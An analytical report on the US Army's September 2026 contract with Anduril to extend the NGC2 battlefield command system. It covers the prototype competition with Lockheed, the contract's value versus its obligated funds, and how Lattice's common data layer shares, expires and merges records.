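# The US Army's 2026 contract with Anduril to expand its Next Generation Command and Control system

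## What NGC2 is and what it replaces

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new battlefield software and network. On 30 September 2026 the Army gave Anduril Industries, a defense technology company, a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, as Ceder reported in *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). The contract pays to extend NGC2's shared data software to more units, beginning with I Corps in the Pacific.

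### One target, several staffs

Command and control (C2) is how commanders learn what is happening, decide, and pass orders to their units. Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, described it in *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026) as "a commander understanding the fight and acting on it". Much of it is routine coordination, as in an ordinary artillery mission.

Suppose a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, is flying a drone whose camera picks up an enemy rocket launcher behind a ridge. The intelligence staff watching the video must tell the operations staff, who want artillery to fire before the launcher drives off. The operations staff send the launcher's location to the artillery staff, who work out which guns can reach it and pass the crews the data for the shot. Friendly helicopters and drones are using the airspace the shells will cross, so whoever manages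 it has to move those aircraft or delay the firing. Meanwhile, a logistics officer needs to know how many shells the gun crews have left.

Under the older arrangement, each of these staffs uses its own computer system. DefenseScoop's *How the Army built Next-Gen Command and Control*, which draws on interviews with the officers involved, traces this to the military's switch from pins on cork boards to software. Each specialist community developed a system for its own job, and the systems exchanged data poorly.

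The older systems lose time mostly when information passes from one person or system to another. In some units, drone video stayed with the intelligence staff, who relayed what they saw by radio or message. Soldiers compared the process to a game of Telephone. Artillery soldiers entered data by hand. In the U.S. Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army*, Sgt. Maj. Kenneth Alexander said the benefit of the new software was that it ended this manual entry and the mistakes that came with it.

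Clearing the airspace was slow too. *When Seconds Count* (Ballew, 2026) reports that it took a well-trained team more than 45 minutes with the old method, and under 5 minutes with a new set of airspace applications that soldiers used in July 2026. Ballew was writing for the Army about an Army product, and does not say how many missions were timed or how crowded the airspace was. Even if the old figure is twice too high, the old method took more than 20 minutes, long enough for a targeted rocket launcher to leave.

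### The older systems

In October 2025, Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, a deputy chief of staff of the Army, counted 13 separate command systems that NGC2 "could potentially replace." MeriTalk (2025) wrote that NGC2 had replaced them, but Rey's wording was more accurate, since one division had fired its first live artillery missions with the new software just a month before he spoke.

The Warfighter Information Network-Tactical (WIN-T) was the main network connecting command posts, carrying voice, video and data over satellite and line-of-sight links. The Army compared it to a home internet connection in *Army celebrates first generation network fielding completion*, and began issuing it in 2004 for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. By 2012 the first version had reached every unit due to receive it, according to the U.S. Army's *Warfighter Information Network-Tactical (WIN-T) Increment 1*. That version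 served battalion headquarters and above, and soldiers had to pull over by the side of the road to connect. Having to stop makes a headquarters easier to find, and in Ukraine even a faint signal can bring a drone attack within minutes, as Lawrence notes in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026). The Army began taking WIN-T equipment back from III Armored Corps, in Texas, in September 2026.

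The main system for artillery is the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), in service for more than 30 years. Army Times (2025) reported that its users were used to working around its faults, and Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, said troubleshooting was a normal part of operating it. His division developed the NGC2 prototype, so he is hardly neutral, but his complaint is specific. *From Vietnam to the future* (Rogers, 2025) makes a milder version of it, saying that AFATDS did its job for decades but that its architecture limited its speed and made it hard to connect to newer technology.

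Other staffs had their own equivalents. ALSSA, a military center that writes doctrine for several services, names the Tactical Airspace Integration System as the Army's tool for managing aircraft. Intelligence staffs had the Distributed Common Ground System. Logisticians have the Global Combat Support System-Army. Col. Paul Smith's *NGC2* (January 2026), which argues for the new program from inside the Army, describes the command systems that support commanders on supply questions as still cumbersome and badly integrated. PEO C3T's *2016 Portfolio Book* (2016), an Army catalogue, has separate entries for command-post software, fire support and computing in vehicles.

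Even if everything goes well, NGC2 will replace only some of this older software, and the rest will still be in use when the contract ends. The 4th Infantry Division fired what it said was its last AFATDS round in September 2025 and moved to a successor. The 25th Infantry Division, which works alongside other services in the Pacific, has instead tested whether NGC2 can exchange data with AFATDS. Col. Tyler Olsen, who works on requirements for the program, says in *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* (2026) that he wants the logistics system to stay and exchange data with NGC2 in both directions.

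The 4th Infantry Division became the Army's first fully digitized division about 25 years ago, Marino recalls in *Accelerating Transformation* (2026), so a lack of computers does not explain why the Army needs NGC2. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) calls NGC2 the "latest swing" at a problem the Army has repeatedly tried to solve. Any claim that this attempt is different has to rest on how NGC2's designers combined its parts.

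### The four layers

The Army describes NGC2 as "not a single program or technology" in *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). It is a stack of four layers, each of which depends on the ones beneath it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, defines them in much the same way in *Army Modernization* (2026). From the bottom up:

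| Layer | What it does | One component |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Moves data between users over radios, satellites and 5G | Satellite antennas for soldiers on foot |
| Infrastructure | Provides computing and storage, with or without a connection to the cloud | Servers that process data close to the front |
| Data | Collects, translates and distributes data so that any approved application can use it | Lattice, Anduril's software platform |
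| Applications | Gives soldiers the tools they see on a screen | The Artillery Execution Suite, successor to AFATDS |

Olsen uses fuel as an example. Under the old method, a commander gets a spreadsheet of fuel reports, each only as current as the last time someone filled it in. In NGC2, a company's fuel data would travel over the transport layer to a server. The data layer would check it and combine it with other reports. An application would then tell the commander that the company will need resupply in 18 hours and suggest where to put the fuel beforehand. In January 2026, Olsen described this capability as still in development and said the forecast helps only if units report accurately and on time.

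When the Army delivers all four layers together to one unit, it calls the result the full stack. The division between layers matters for judging the contract because the first work under it concerns the data layer. If the launcher's location never reaches the guns, the cause might be the data software, a jammed radio, an overheated server or a badly designed screen. The Army has a different program manager for each layer, so the question of who is responsible for a failure will come up often.

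### Divisions, corps and the two upgrades

Several battalions make up an Army brigade, several brigades make up a division of roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers, and a corps commands several divisions. Army doctrine has treated the division as the principal fighting formation since October 2022, according to a document on DVIDS, the military's media service, and the Army built its NGC2 prototypes around divisions. The system is also meant for corps. *'Really opened our eyes'* (Heininger, 2025) describes it as equipment for three-star headquarters and below, and a three-star general normally commands a corps. I Corps, headquartered in Washington state, commands four divisions across the Pacific, according to Anduril, as Lawrence reported in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026).

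NGC2 is easy to confuse with Command and Control Fix (C2 Fix), a separate, quick upgrade that the Army began in response to the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Army assembled C2 Fix largely from commercial hardware and parts of existing programs. GAO found that by April 2025 it comprised 19 hardware technologies, including antennas that hang from tethered drones to extend radio range and kits that connect different kinds of radio. It also includes commercial software that shows everyone the same map of the battlefield, though the Army regards that software as a stopgap. The Army gave C2 Fix to three divisions (the 25th Infantry and the 82nd and 101st Airborne) and one brigade of the 10th Mountain Division.

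An Army official told GAO that C2 Fix had succeeded because commanders could set up and take down command posts quickly without losing communications. Trials also showed that off-the-shelf kits needed strengthening and waterproofing for mud, mountains and dense forest.

NGC2 is the long-term replacement, with new hardware, new applications and a new data layer. Army officials called C2 Fix a "down payment" on it because some equipment, such as antennas for low-orbit satellites, carries over. The two overlap further in the 25th Infantry Division, which put NGC2 software on the C2 Fix equipment it already had, while the 4th Infantry Division's prototype started from scratch, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. An Army statement that a unit "has NGC2" therefore doesn't establish which layers the unit has or how old the underlying hardware is.

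### From a demonstration to a program office

The program began in Army Futures Command, which was then responsible for working out what the Army would need next. Its commander, Gen. James Rainey, told two colonels, Michael Kaloostian and Matt Skaggs, to "fix the network". Neither had a formal background in technology or in buying it, according to DefenseScoop, but both had used such systems in conventional and special operations units. Skaggs had also worked on the troubled intelligence system. The two colonels planned first to move each staff function off its own hardware, then to get rid of the separate data models, so that everyone would see the same data at the same time.

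In March 2024, at the Army's Project Convergence experiment, the designers gave a rudimentary demonstration that the architecture could pass data. Ellis, who later directed the Futures Command team for command and control, said much of it had involved pretend nodes. Kaloostian believes NGC2 would never have happened without the demonstration. In September 2024 the designers first tested how the architecture behaved on a strained network with poor links. That month the Army also started the formal planning phase for acquiring the software.

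The Army ran a larger test, which it called a proof of principle, at Fort Irwin, California, in March 2025. A tank battalion of the 1st Armored Division put the system on its vehicles, which were linked through a brigade command post to a corps headquarters. For the first time, the system carried classified information at scale over a real tactical network. Light infantry usually gets new network equipment first because it has fewer vehicles to fit out, but Kaloostian wanted to start with the hardest case.

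The Army reported afterwards that soldiers had found communications faster, equipment smaller and data more complete, and that the experiment had validated the approach, but it gave no measurements. Many of the published comments also date from very early in the experiment. DefenseScoop spoke to soldiers at Fort Irwin before they had run the battle scenario, and Heininger's article, which includes enthusiastic quotations, appeared while the experiment was still in its first stages. The evidence suggests that one battalion and the headquarters above it could work with the system, and that the soldiers liked what they had seen. The Army planned to move the equipment to the 4th Infantry Division to test whether it would work across a whole division.

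The Army gave the NGC2 experiment its own program office on 11 April 2025, as Kress (2025) reported in *Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) becomes official program office*. Col. Chris Anderson, who had previously managed Army intelligence systems, took charge of the office at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Futures Command kept a say as "product owner", and the new office became responsible for getting companies to build the system and the Army to field it.

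### Anduril

Anduril is a California company that makes military hardware and software. It owns Lattice, the proprietary platform on which the common data layer runs. DefenseScoop (2026) describes the company as a key integrator for the Army, meaning a firm that gets other firms' equipment to work together. In October 2025, Anduril won a competition to supply fire-control software for shooting down drones (Ames, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*, 2025). It also shares the production orders for TITAN, an Army intelligence ground station, with the software company Palantir (Lawrence, *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*, 2026). Anduril and its partners took part in the Fort Irwin experiment in March 2025, four months before the Army hired them to build the prototype for a full division.

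## How the Army chose Anduril and what the contract commits it to

The Army signed the $1.8 billion contract 14 months after it first hired Anduril to equip a full division. In that time, it paid for a rival prototype, signed a much larger purchasing agreement with Anduril, and picked Anduril's data software over the rival's.

| Date | Decision | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | Prototype agreement with Anduril for the 4th Infantry Division | $99.6 million over 11 months |
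| 2 September 2025 | Prototype agreement with Lockheed Martin for the 25th Infantry Division | $26 million over up to 16 months |
| 13 March 2026 | Enterprise contract for all of Anduril's commercial products | Up to $20 billion over ten years |
| 22 June 2026 | Choice of Anduril to lead the common data layer | No figure given |
| 30 September 2026 | Contract to extend the common data layer, starting with I Corps | $162.8 million at first, up to $1.8 billion over five years |

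Defense News (2025) reported Anduril's prototype award a full year before Project Convergence-Capstone 6 (PC-C6), the July 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin that closed the prototype phase. The 4th Infantry Division went to PC-C6 to try out what Anduril had already built. Some press reports get this order wrong. In Ceder's account of the September award, the Army hired Anduril to develop the prototype after PC-C6.

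### Two prototypes

The July 2025 deal was an other transaction agreement (OTA), a type of federal agreement that is exempt from many normal contracting rules and often used for prototypes. In its announcement, the U.S. Army described the deal as the continuation of an existing OTA with Anduril's team, which it said would let it "maintain momentum". So the Army didn't hold a new competition for the first division. Anduril and its partners, including Palantir, had to deliver the full stack, and the division planned to use it as its main command system at PC-C6.

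The second prototype did come out of a competition. The Army published a Commercial Solutions Opening, a standing invitation for companies to propose commercial technology, and more than 80 vendors offered to lead a team or supply a component, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). Lockheed Martin won an OTA that covered only the data layer. The 25th Infantry Division would run Lockheed's software on its existing C2 Fix equipment.

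The Army said it was paying for two designs to see how heavy units, with their armored vehicles, and light infantry would use NGC2 differently, and to have more than one option for the data software. Joseph Welch, then deputy to the head of Army Futures Command, said the two agreements would also test different ways of sharing responsibility between the Army and its contractors. "This isn't the end of competition, this is the beginning," he said. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* also describes a practical reason, which is that the Army owns a mixture of old and modernized equipment. A prototype built from scratch in Colorado would have taught it little about putting new software on the equipment that most units will keep for years.

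This was a sensible way to learn about NGC2, but a poor way to find out which company had the better data layer. Anduril's agreement was worth almost four times as much as Lockheed's in total, and about $9.1 million a month compared with $1.6 million. Much of that gap must reflect scope, since Anduril was also supplying hardware, networks and applications, but this difference in scope also makes the data layers harder to compare. If artillery data moved faster in the 4th Division, the cause could have been Lattice, the newer servers and radios it ran on, or the extra engineers that the larger sum paid for. Anduril's team also had a head start from the Fort Irwin experiment.

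DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that both the Army and industry had described the two prototype efforts as complementary. That was a fair description for the first few months, but the efforts became competitors when the Army decided to have a single common data layer and had to pick someone to lead it.

### The enterprise contract

In March 2026, while both prototypes were still in trials, the Army signed an enterprise contract with Anduril that had little apparent connection to NGC2. It replaced more than 120 separate procurement actions that the government had used to buy the company's products. The contract sets terms and prices in advance and gives larger discounts as the government spends more. According to the U.S. Army (2026), it runs for five years, and the Army can extend it for five more.

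The contract covers much more than shooting down drones, which the officials who promoted it mainly talked about. According to the Pentagon's notice, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities* (2026), it covers Lattice, hardware, data, computing and technical support, and funding is set order by order. Any authorized federal agency can buy through it.

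Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, tried to clear up confusion about the $20 billion figure. "There's no money attached to it," he told reporters, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* (2026). He compared the contract to an ordering guide. It is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, in which the two sides agree on what the government may buy and at what price, and the government decides later how much it wants. The first order, for counter-drone software, was worth $87 million, or about 0.4% of the $20 billion maximum.

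Anduril was the only bidder for this contract, and the Army did not open it to competition, according to *W9128Z26DA001* on HigherGov, a website that republishes federal procurement records. HigherGov's *Anduril Enterprise Contract (EC)* (2026) summarizes the Army's justification, which was that no other vendor had shown it could provide Anduril's full suite of products. This is nearly true by definition, since other companies don't normally sell Anduril's products. It is a reasonable enough argument for bundling 120 purchases into one, but it doesn't show whether Lattice was the best choice for a particular job.

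The Army seems to have expected that objection. It said the enterprise contract "will not substitute for competition on any future programs", and the justification allows for orders that follow a competition Anduril has won elsewhere. On that reading, the contract is only a way of paying, and the Army must still choose its supplier on the merits each time. Whether it did so for NGC2 depends on what happened in June.

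### The choice in June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the Army announced that Anduril would lead the "common data baseline", its name for the version of the common data layer that every unit is to use. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) sets out who supplies what. Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry together carry data between the cloud and computers near the front. Raft, a smaller data company, provides the registries of existing data and services, and the tools that convert data between formats.

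Lockheed Martin (2025) named Raft first among the partners on its own prototype team, which lost to Anduril's. Raft now supplies part of the baseline, so the Army's description of the result as a "converged data layer architecture" has a factual basis.

The Army said that ten months of feedback and data from training events with both divisions informed its choice of Anduril. It singled out two exercises from May 2026. In Ivy Mass, the 4th Division used NGC2 across two training areas in Colorado under simulated cyber and electronic attack. In Lightning Surge 3, the 25th Division connected sensors, artillery and airspace management from Hawaii, the mainland and the Philippines at once. The Army's statement includes no selection criteria, scores or measured comparison of the two data layers.

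An outsider therefore can't tell whether the Army preferred Lattice because it moved data better, cost less to run, or pleased the soldiers more. Anduril may also have simply been further along. The 4th Division had finished Ivy Mass, the last of its six planned exercises before PC-C6, while Lockheed told Breaking Defense that three of its six Lightning Surge exercises were still to come. Lockheed's agreement also had up to six months left to run. Lockheed had been given less time and a quarter of the money, so its system would probably have looked less mature even if the design was just as good.

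The date is also odd because the Army chose its data layer before the hardest test of it. PC-C6 was then a month away, and the Army's own statement called it the "culminating event" for testing NGC2 against a live opposing force. The Army had some good reasons not to wait. Two divisions on two data layers would have diverged further with each exercise, and choosing in June let both start moving to common components straight away. Anduril's 11-month agreement, counted from its announcement, also ran out that month. But choosing then meant that PC-C6 could only test whether the chosen design was good enough, rather than compare the two.

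The Army had the results from PC-C6 before it signed the September contract. On 29 July, at the end of the exercise, it announced that NGC2 was ready to scale. Poor results could in principle have shrunk or delayed the contract. But by late July the 25th Division was already due to switch to Anduril's software, and going back to Lockheed's would have meant reversing a five-week-old decision.

### What Lockheed kept

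Lockheed remains the lead for the full stack in the 25th Division. In 2025 the Army hired it to build a data layer on top of equipment supplied by others, but the company is now responsible for nearly all of the division's system except the design of the data layer. It adapts applications, algorithms and hardware to what the division's commanders want, runs the remaining Lightning Surge exercises with them, and helps to install Anduril's software.

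Zach Kramer, who leads Anduril's work on mission command, told reporters in June that the company had already begun putting its data layer into the 25th Division. He hoped to finish by the end of the year, "if not sooner", DefenseScoop reported. Lockheed said in a statement that it would play an integral role and work with the lead for the data layer, but did not name Anduril. It also said it would keep looking at other openings in NGC2.

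Having Lockheed install Anduril's product after losing to it is risky because, when something fails in the 25th Division, Anduril can blame the way Lockheed set up the servers and Lockheed can blame Lattice. Kramer's deadline gives an early check on the arrangement. The 25th Division already has soldiers who know NGC2 and a contractor team on site, so if Anduril's data layer is still not running there in early 2027, the much larger job in I Corps is likely to be late as well.

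### How to read the $1.8 billion

Anduril announced the September award on 5 October in a release headed "Anduril Continues to Scale Next-Generation Command and Control Across the Army", which Targeted News Service circulated the next day. When Lawrence asked the Army about the award, a spokesperson said it had nothing to add. The figures in most news reports therefore come from Anduril. They are probably right, but Anduril chose which ones to release.

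The contract's base period is the work the Army ordered at the start, worth $162.8 million. An option is further work that the Army may order later on terms already in the contract. The Army alone decides whether to use an option or let it lapse. The ceiling of $1.8 billion is the most the contract can be worth if the Army uses every option. McMiler (2026), in *Anduril Lands Up to $1.8B Army NGC2 Fielding Contract*, confirms that options make up everything beyond the base period.

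The base period accounts for about 9% of the ceiling. The Army may spend the other $1.64 billion but doesn't have to, so reporting that Anduril "won $1.8 billion" is wrong in the same way as the messages Steckman received about the $20 billion.

Spread evenly over five years, the ceiling comes to $360 million a year. At that rate the Army would spend $162.8 million in under six months. If the base period lasts longer than that, the Army is starting below the average rate and would have to spend faster later to reach the ceiling. How much faster depends on the length of the base period, which neither Lawrence nor McMiler gives. The table shows the required increase for three possible lengths.

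| If the base period lasts | Yearly rate during it | Yearly rate afterwards needed to reach $1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $163 million | $409 million |
| 18 months | $109 million | $468 million |
| 24 months | $81 million | $546 million |

To reach the ceiling, even in the 12-month case, spending would have to rise to two and a half times its starting rate and stay there for four years. This is possible, since Breaking Defense reported that the Army plans to put NGC2 in all 11 of its active divisions within five years. The contract covers about the same span, so the options may well be meant for divisions outside I Corps. The ceiling is still not a reliable forecast, because contracting officers tend to set ceilings high. Doing so costs nothing and avoids the extra paperwork required if a ceiling turns out too low.

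The base period is also worth only about 1.6 times the 2025 prototype agreement, which equipped one division, whereas I Corps has four. The comparison is rough because the prototype money paid for all four layers, while Lawrence describes the base period as focused on the data layer, and software costs less to copy than radios. Still, it suggests that the first $162.8 million will be enough to start the work in I Corps but may not be enough to finish it.

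The contract does not cover everything NGC2 needs. For example, the Army is buying much of the application layer separately, and in October 2026 it gave nine companies a total of $93.6 million for that work (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

### Value and obligation

An obligation, often the smallest amount listed for a contract, is money the government has legally committed to pay. A contract can have a large value and no obligation on the day the government signs it. The Department of War's *Contracts for May 5, 2026* (2026) reports that the Air Force raised the ceiling of an Anduril contract for a space surveillance network from $99.7 million to $200 million without obligating any funds at that point.

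The Army's counter-drone awards of September 2026 had the same gap between announced value and obligated money, on a larger scale. Officials announced ten awards worth billions of dollars in total but had obligated only $50 million, less than 1% of that amount. The rest depended on Congress providing money in the new fiscal year, according to *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026).

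The press accounts give the value of the NGC2 contract's base period, $162.8 million, but not how much of it the Army obligated on 30 September. The Army may have obligated the full amount or a small first installment. Federal contracts also normally let the government stop work early and pay only for work already done and the costs of winding down. So $162.8 million is best read as the upper limit of what the Army had ordered by the end of September.

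### Is it an order under the enterprise contract?

The September award is probably an order under the Army's $20 billion enterprise contract with Anduril, though neither the Army nor Anduril has said so in the published accounts. Officials told Breaking Defense that the Army's choice of Anduril in June fell under that contract, and the September award pays for the same data layer from the same company. The enterprise contract covers Lattice and related services, and the Army created it to avoid negotiating a new contract with Anduril each time. Press reports describe the September award as a contract with its own base period and options, but a single order can have those too. McMiler lists the $20 billion contract among Anduril's other Army work, which does not settle whether the September award falls under it.

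If the award is an order, its $1.8 billion is part of the $20 billion, so adding the two figures would count the $1.8 billion twice.

It also affects who pays for delays. The enterprise contract is firm-fixed-price, so the Army pays an agreed sum and Anduril bears the extra cost if the work takes longer than planned. An order under it should work the same way. A separate contract could instead reimburse Anduril's costs, in which case the Army would pay the extra cost of a slow installation in the Pacific. Even a fixed price protects the Army only if the order clearly defines what counts as finished. A requirement to install the data layer at I Corps headquarters is much easier to meet than a requirement that a brigade be able to pass targets to the guns with its satellite link jammed. The accounts of the award don't include a definition of finished work.

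If the award is an order, the Army is buying from Anduril under a contract on which nobody else bid, and the only competition behind it was the uneven one between the two prototypes. I think that competition was real, because the Army tried both products with soldiers over many months, which is more testing than many software purchases get. But Lockheed had less money, less time and a narrower task, and the Army has not published the results that would show whether this made a difference.

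Federal records can show whether the September award is an order under the enterprise contract. The record number of such an order begins with the enterprise contract's number, W9128Z26DA001. HigherGov, for example, lists a small counter-drone order from May 2026 as *W9128Z26DA001-W912CH26FA104*. If the September award's number begins the same way, it is an order. The record would normally also give the type of pricing, the end date and the amount obligated. It is less likely to show what Anduril must deliver, how many options there are, or what the Army wants to see before it uses one.

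Any dissatisfaction would probably show first in how the Army uses those options. If I Corps found the data layer unreliable, the Army wouldn't have to cancel anything. It could let the base period run out, order less than planned, or order nothing, all without an announcement. An unused option would be ambiguous evidence, since the Army might equally have run short of money or paid through another contract. If the Army exercised a large option soon after I Corps used the software in the field, that would be easier to interpret, especially if the Army said what I Corps had found.

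## How the common data layer works and how far it is open to other suppliers

The common data layer is meant to let the artillery staff and the airspace manager work from the same record of a rocket launcher. Most of the detail below on how it works comes from Anduril's published technical documentation for companies connecting their products to Lattice. That documentation covers the commercial product, so the Army's version may have different settings or extra parts.

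### From a sensor report to a shared record

Lattice stores everything of interest as an "entity". According to Anduril's *Entities overview*, an entity can be a track, meaning something friendly forces don't control, such as a vehicle that a camera has picked up. It can also be a friendly asset, such as a drone, or a shape on the map, such as a zone that aircraft must avoid. Each entity has fields, most of them optional, for its position, its type, whether it is friendly or hostile, and which product reported it and when. If a drone has located a vehicle that nobody has identified yet, Lattice sends out the incomplete record and others can fill in the missing fields.

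A report goes through five steps on its way to a soldier's screen.

| Step | What happens | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A sensor, vehicle or soldier sends a report to a nearby computer | Makers of the sensors and devices |
| Translation | Software converts the report into the shared format | Raft |
| Registration | A registry lists the data so that applications can find it | Raft |
| Copying | The data mesh sends the record to other computers and to the cloud | Anduril and Palantir |
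| Reading | Applications pick out the records they need | Many companies |

The U.S. Army described this division of labor in its June 2026 announcement. A data mesh is a group of computers that pass data directly to each other instead of through a central server. The Army credits the mesh to Lattice and Foundry together without specifying what each one does. Since Lattice runs on small computers in vehicles and command posts, Foundry probably runs mostly in the cloud. Raft also handles federation, which lets an application search data in several places without first moving it all to one place.

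Ceder names a fourth builder of the baseline, the AI company Striveworks. DefenseScoop reported in 2025 that Striveworks was on Anduril's prototype team, along with Palantir and Microsoft. Neither Ceder nor the Army explains what Striveworks contributes to the data layer.

Translation can introduce small errors that are hard to notice. A newer version of Anduril's *Entities overview* lists the exact type names a supplier must use for Lattice to draw a specific icon. "HELICOPTER (HELO)" produces a helicopter, while "HELICOPTER" produces a generic aircraft symbol. The public list includes HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launcher, but no general entry for rocket launchers. If a supplier's software labeled an enemy vehicle "rocket launcher", Lattice would therefore show a generic land symbol in the correct position. The Army may use a longer list, but every supplier has to get many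 such details right.

Timestamps can cause a more serious error. To save processing, Lattice sends out an update when a record's source time changes, without comparing the old and new contents. If a supplier's software corrects the launcher's position but leaves the old time in place, other computers could keep the wrong position. The artillery crew would then see the target in the wrong place, with no sign that the supplier's software had caused the error.

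### One sighting with good links

This section again uses the illustrative mission in which a brigade's drone finds an enemy rocket launcher behind a ridge. The rules the mission follows come from Anduril's documentation.

The drone's operators work from a vehicle with a small computer, called a node, that runs Lattice. Software connected to the drone's camera detects another vehicle and creates a track with a position, a time and the name of the product that reported it. The software sends the track only to the operators' node. From there, the mesh copies it to the artillery command post, brigade headquarters and division headquarters.

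An intelligence sergeant watches the video and marks the track as hostile. Anduril calls this an override: someone changes a field in a record that another user or system created, and the change spreads to the other nodes. Nobody has to retype the coordinates for the other applications. The artillery application reads the updated record and works out which guns can reach the launcher, and the airspace application compares the launcher's position with the tracks of friendly helicopters.

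Photographs travel separately, as files. According to Anduril's *Objects overview*, Lattice looks for a file first on the user's own node, then on other nodes at the same level, then one level up. If it finds the file on another node at the same level, it saves a copy on the user's own node. So the first artillery officer to open the drone's photograph may have to wait, but the next person on that node gets it at once.

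Most tracks also have an expiry time. Anduril's sample track expires five minutes after the record is created. While the drone can see the launcher, its software keeps renewing the track. If the launcher drives into a forest, the renewals stop, and a few minutes later the track disappears from everyone's map.

This keeps old targets off the screen, but the part of Lattice that maintains the shared map provides no history. An analyst who wants to know where the launcher was yesterday needs another database, and the Army hasn't said which part of the baseline provides one.

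### The same sighting with headquarters cut off

If jamming cuts the brigade's link to division headquarters a minute before the drone finds the launcher, the brigade's vehicles can still reach each other by radio.

| Computer | What it still holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Drone team's vehicle | The launcher's track and photograph | Anything division has learned since the cut |
| Artillery command post | The launcher's track, and the state of its own guns | Changes that division has made to the airspace plan |
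| Division headquarters | Records that arrived before the cut, until they expire | The launcher |
| Cloud | Records that arrived before the cut, and new data from other brigades | The launcher |

The brigade can still find the launcher, choose the guns and fire. Anduril's *Principles*, a guide for developers, calls this approach "local-first". Developers are supposed to build applications on the assumption that the network will sometimes be unavailable.

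What a node holds when the link fails also depends on how administrators have filtered its data. They can choose which records go to which nodes, for example to save bandwidth. If they had kept a neighboring brigade's positions off the artillery node, the artillery staff could not look them up after the link failed.

Expiry times create a more dangerous problem. Suppose a friendly helicopter was flying near the ridge when the link failed, and the brigade had been receiving its position only through division headquarters. After five minutes without a renewal, its track would expire and disappear from the brigade's maps, just as it would if the helicopter had landed. Unless the airspace application warned its users that the link was down, the artillery could fire through airspace that only looked clear. The safe course would be to check by voice radio, the kind of slow exchange NGC2 is meant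 to replace.

The most direct public evidence that local sharing works comes from Ivy Sting 5, a 4th Infantry Division exercise in March 2026. In one phase, the Army took away satellite and commercial communications and cut a unit's link to higher headquarters. Anduril reports that data still flowed locally and that the division completed a full electronic warfare targeting and firing sequence. Deliberately cutting the link was the right way to test local sharing, but this account comes from the supplier, and the mesh then had only about 65 nodes near the front.

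Some soldiers at PC-C6 had more trouble and temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connectivity problems, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. The radios may have been at fault rather than the data layer, because a tablet that can't reach the nearest node can't share data however well the mesh works.

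After an Ivy Sting exercise in January and February 2026, the Army's own evaluators planned further tests of how the data layer and the cloud work together over degraded communications, according to GAO. They also planned to work on streamlining data translation.

### When the link returns

Once the link is back, the nodes exchange the records they missed. According to Anduril, the views on different nodes "eventually" become consistent, subject to operators' controls. Most of this is simple. For example, if only the brigade has a record of a launcher and only division has a record of a supply convoy, each copies the other's record.

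*DSON*, an article by the defense company Helsing about its own method, uses a shopping list to explain this kind of merging. Two shoppers lose their phone signal, one ticks off milk, the other adds ice, and the phones combine both changes when the signal returns. Helsing's method guarantees that computers with the same updates end up in the same state. Anduril may use a different method, but with any method the computers can all hold the same wrong information.

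Suppose a bridge was on everyone's map before the outage. During the outage, the brigade's scouts find it blocked and mark it as blocked. An hour later, an engineer at division headquarters, working from an old satellite photograph, marks it as open. If the software simply kept the latest entry, every map would show the bridge as open, and the scouts' correct report would be lost. Anduril's overview doesn't explain how Lattice chooses between conflicting overrides.

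Duplicates are another risk. A radar at division may have detected the launcher during the outage and created its own track, in which case the map would show two launchers where there is one. Lattice has software that matches tracks from different sources, but it could mistakenly merge the tracks of two real launchers into one.

Some records may never reach division headquarters. If the drone found the launcher and lost it again while the link was down, the track could expire before headquarters received it. Anduril has applied for a patent on a way to store messages in a "backfill database" within a mesh, according to Verdict's *anduril industries files patent for secure communication system*. That could fill such gaps, though a patent application doesn't show that NGC2 has the feature.

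After a service restart, Lattice does not restore a record that nobody has republished in the previous five minutes, even if its creator set it never to expire. A drone's tracks would soon reappear because the drone renews them constantly, but a no-fire area that an officer drew once by hand might not. Neighboring nodes may be able to supply it again, but not to a node that restarts while isolated. The Army may have changed this behavior in its own version, which would be worth checking before an overheated server restarts during a mission.

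A good test of disconnected operation would therefore continue after the link returns. The Army could cut a brigade off for several hours, have both sides change the same records, restart a few nodes, restore the link, and count the missing, duplicated or wrong records. Ivy Sting 5 showed that a unit could keep fighting while cut off, but Anduril's account doesn't cover how well the two sides' data merged afterwards.

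### What other companies can add

Anduril argues mainly that a common layer reduces the work of connecting applications. If each of 40 applications exchanged data directly with every other, programmers would have to build and maintain 780 connections. With a common layer they need 40, one per application. Many pairs of applications have nothing to exchange, so the actual reduction is smaller, but it grows as the Army adds applications.

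Anduril argues that a common data layer lets the Army add a sensor, application or weapon without rebuilding the underlying system. "No single company should control every element of the Army's command-and-control stack," the company said, as Lawrence reported. It is easy for Anduril to take this position because it leads the work on the data layer, which all the applications depend on. The statement is still a useful public commitment to hold the company to.

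Lattice was open to other companies before NGC2 adopted it. In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anduril a three-year, $100 million contract involving Lattice Mesh, the part of Lattice that shares data between nodes. Breaking Defense reported at the time that other companies could build applications for it without going through Anduril. Lattice also runs on other companies' hardware. At Ivy Sting 5, tanks and Stryker armored vehicles joined the mesh using their existing computers.

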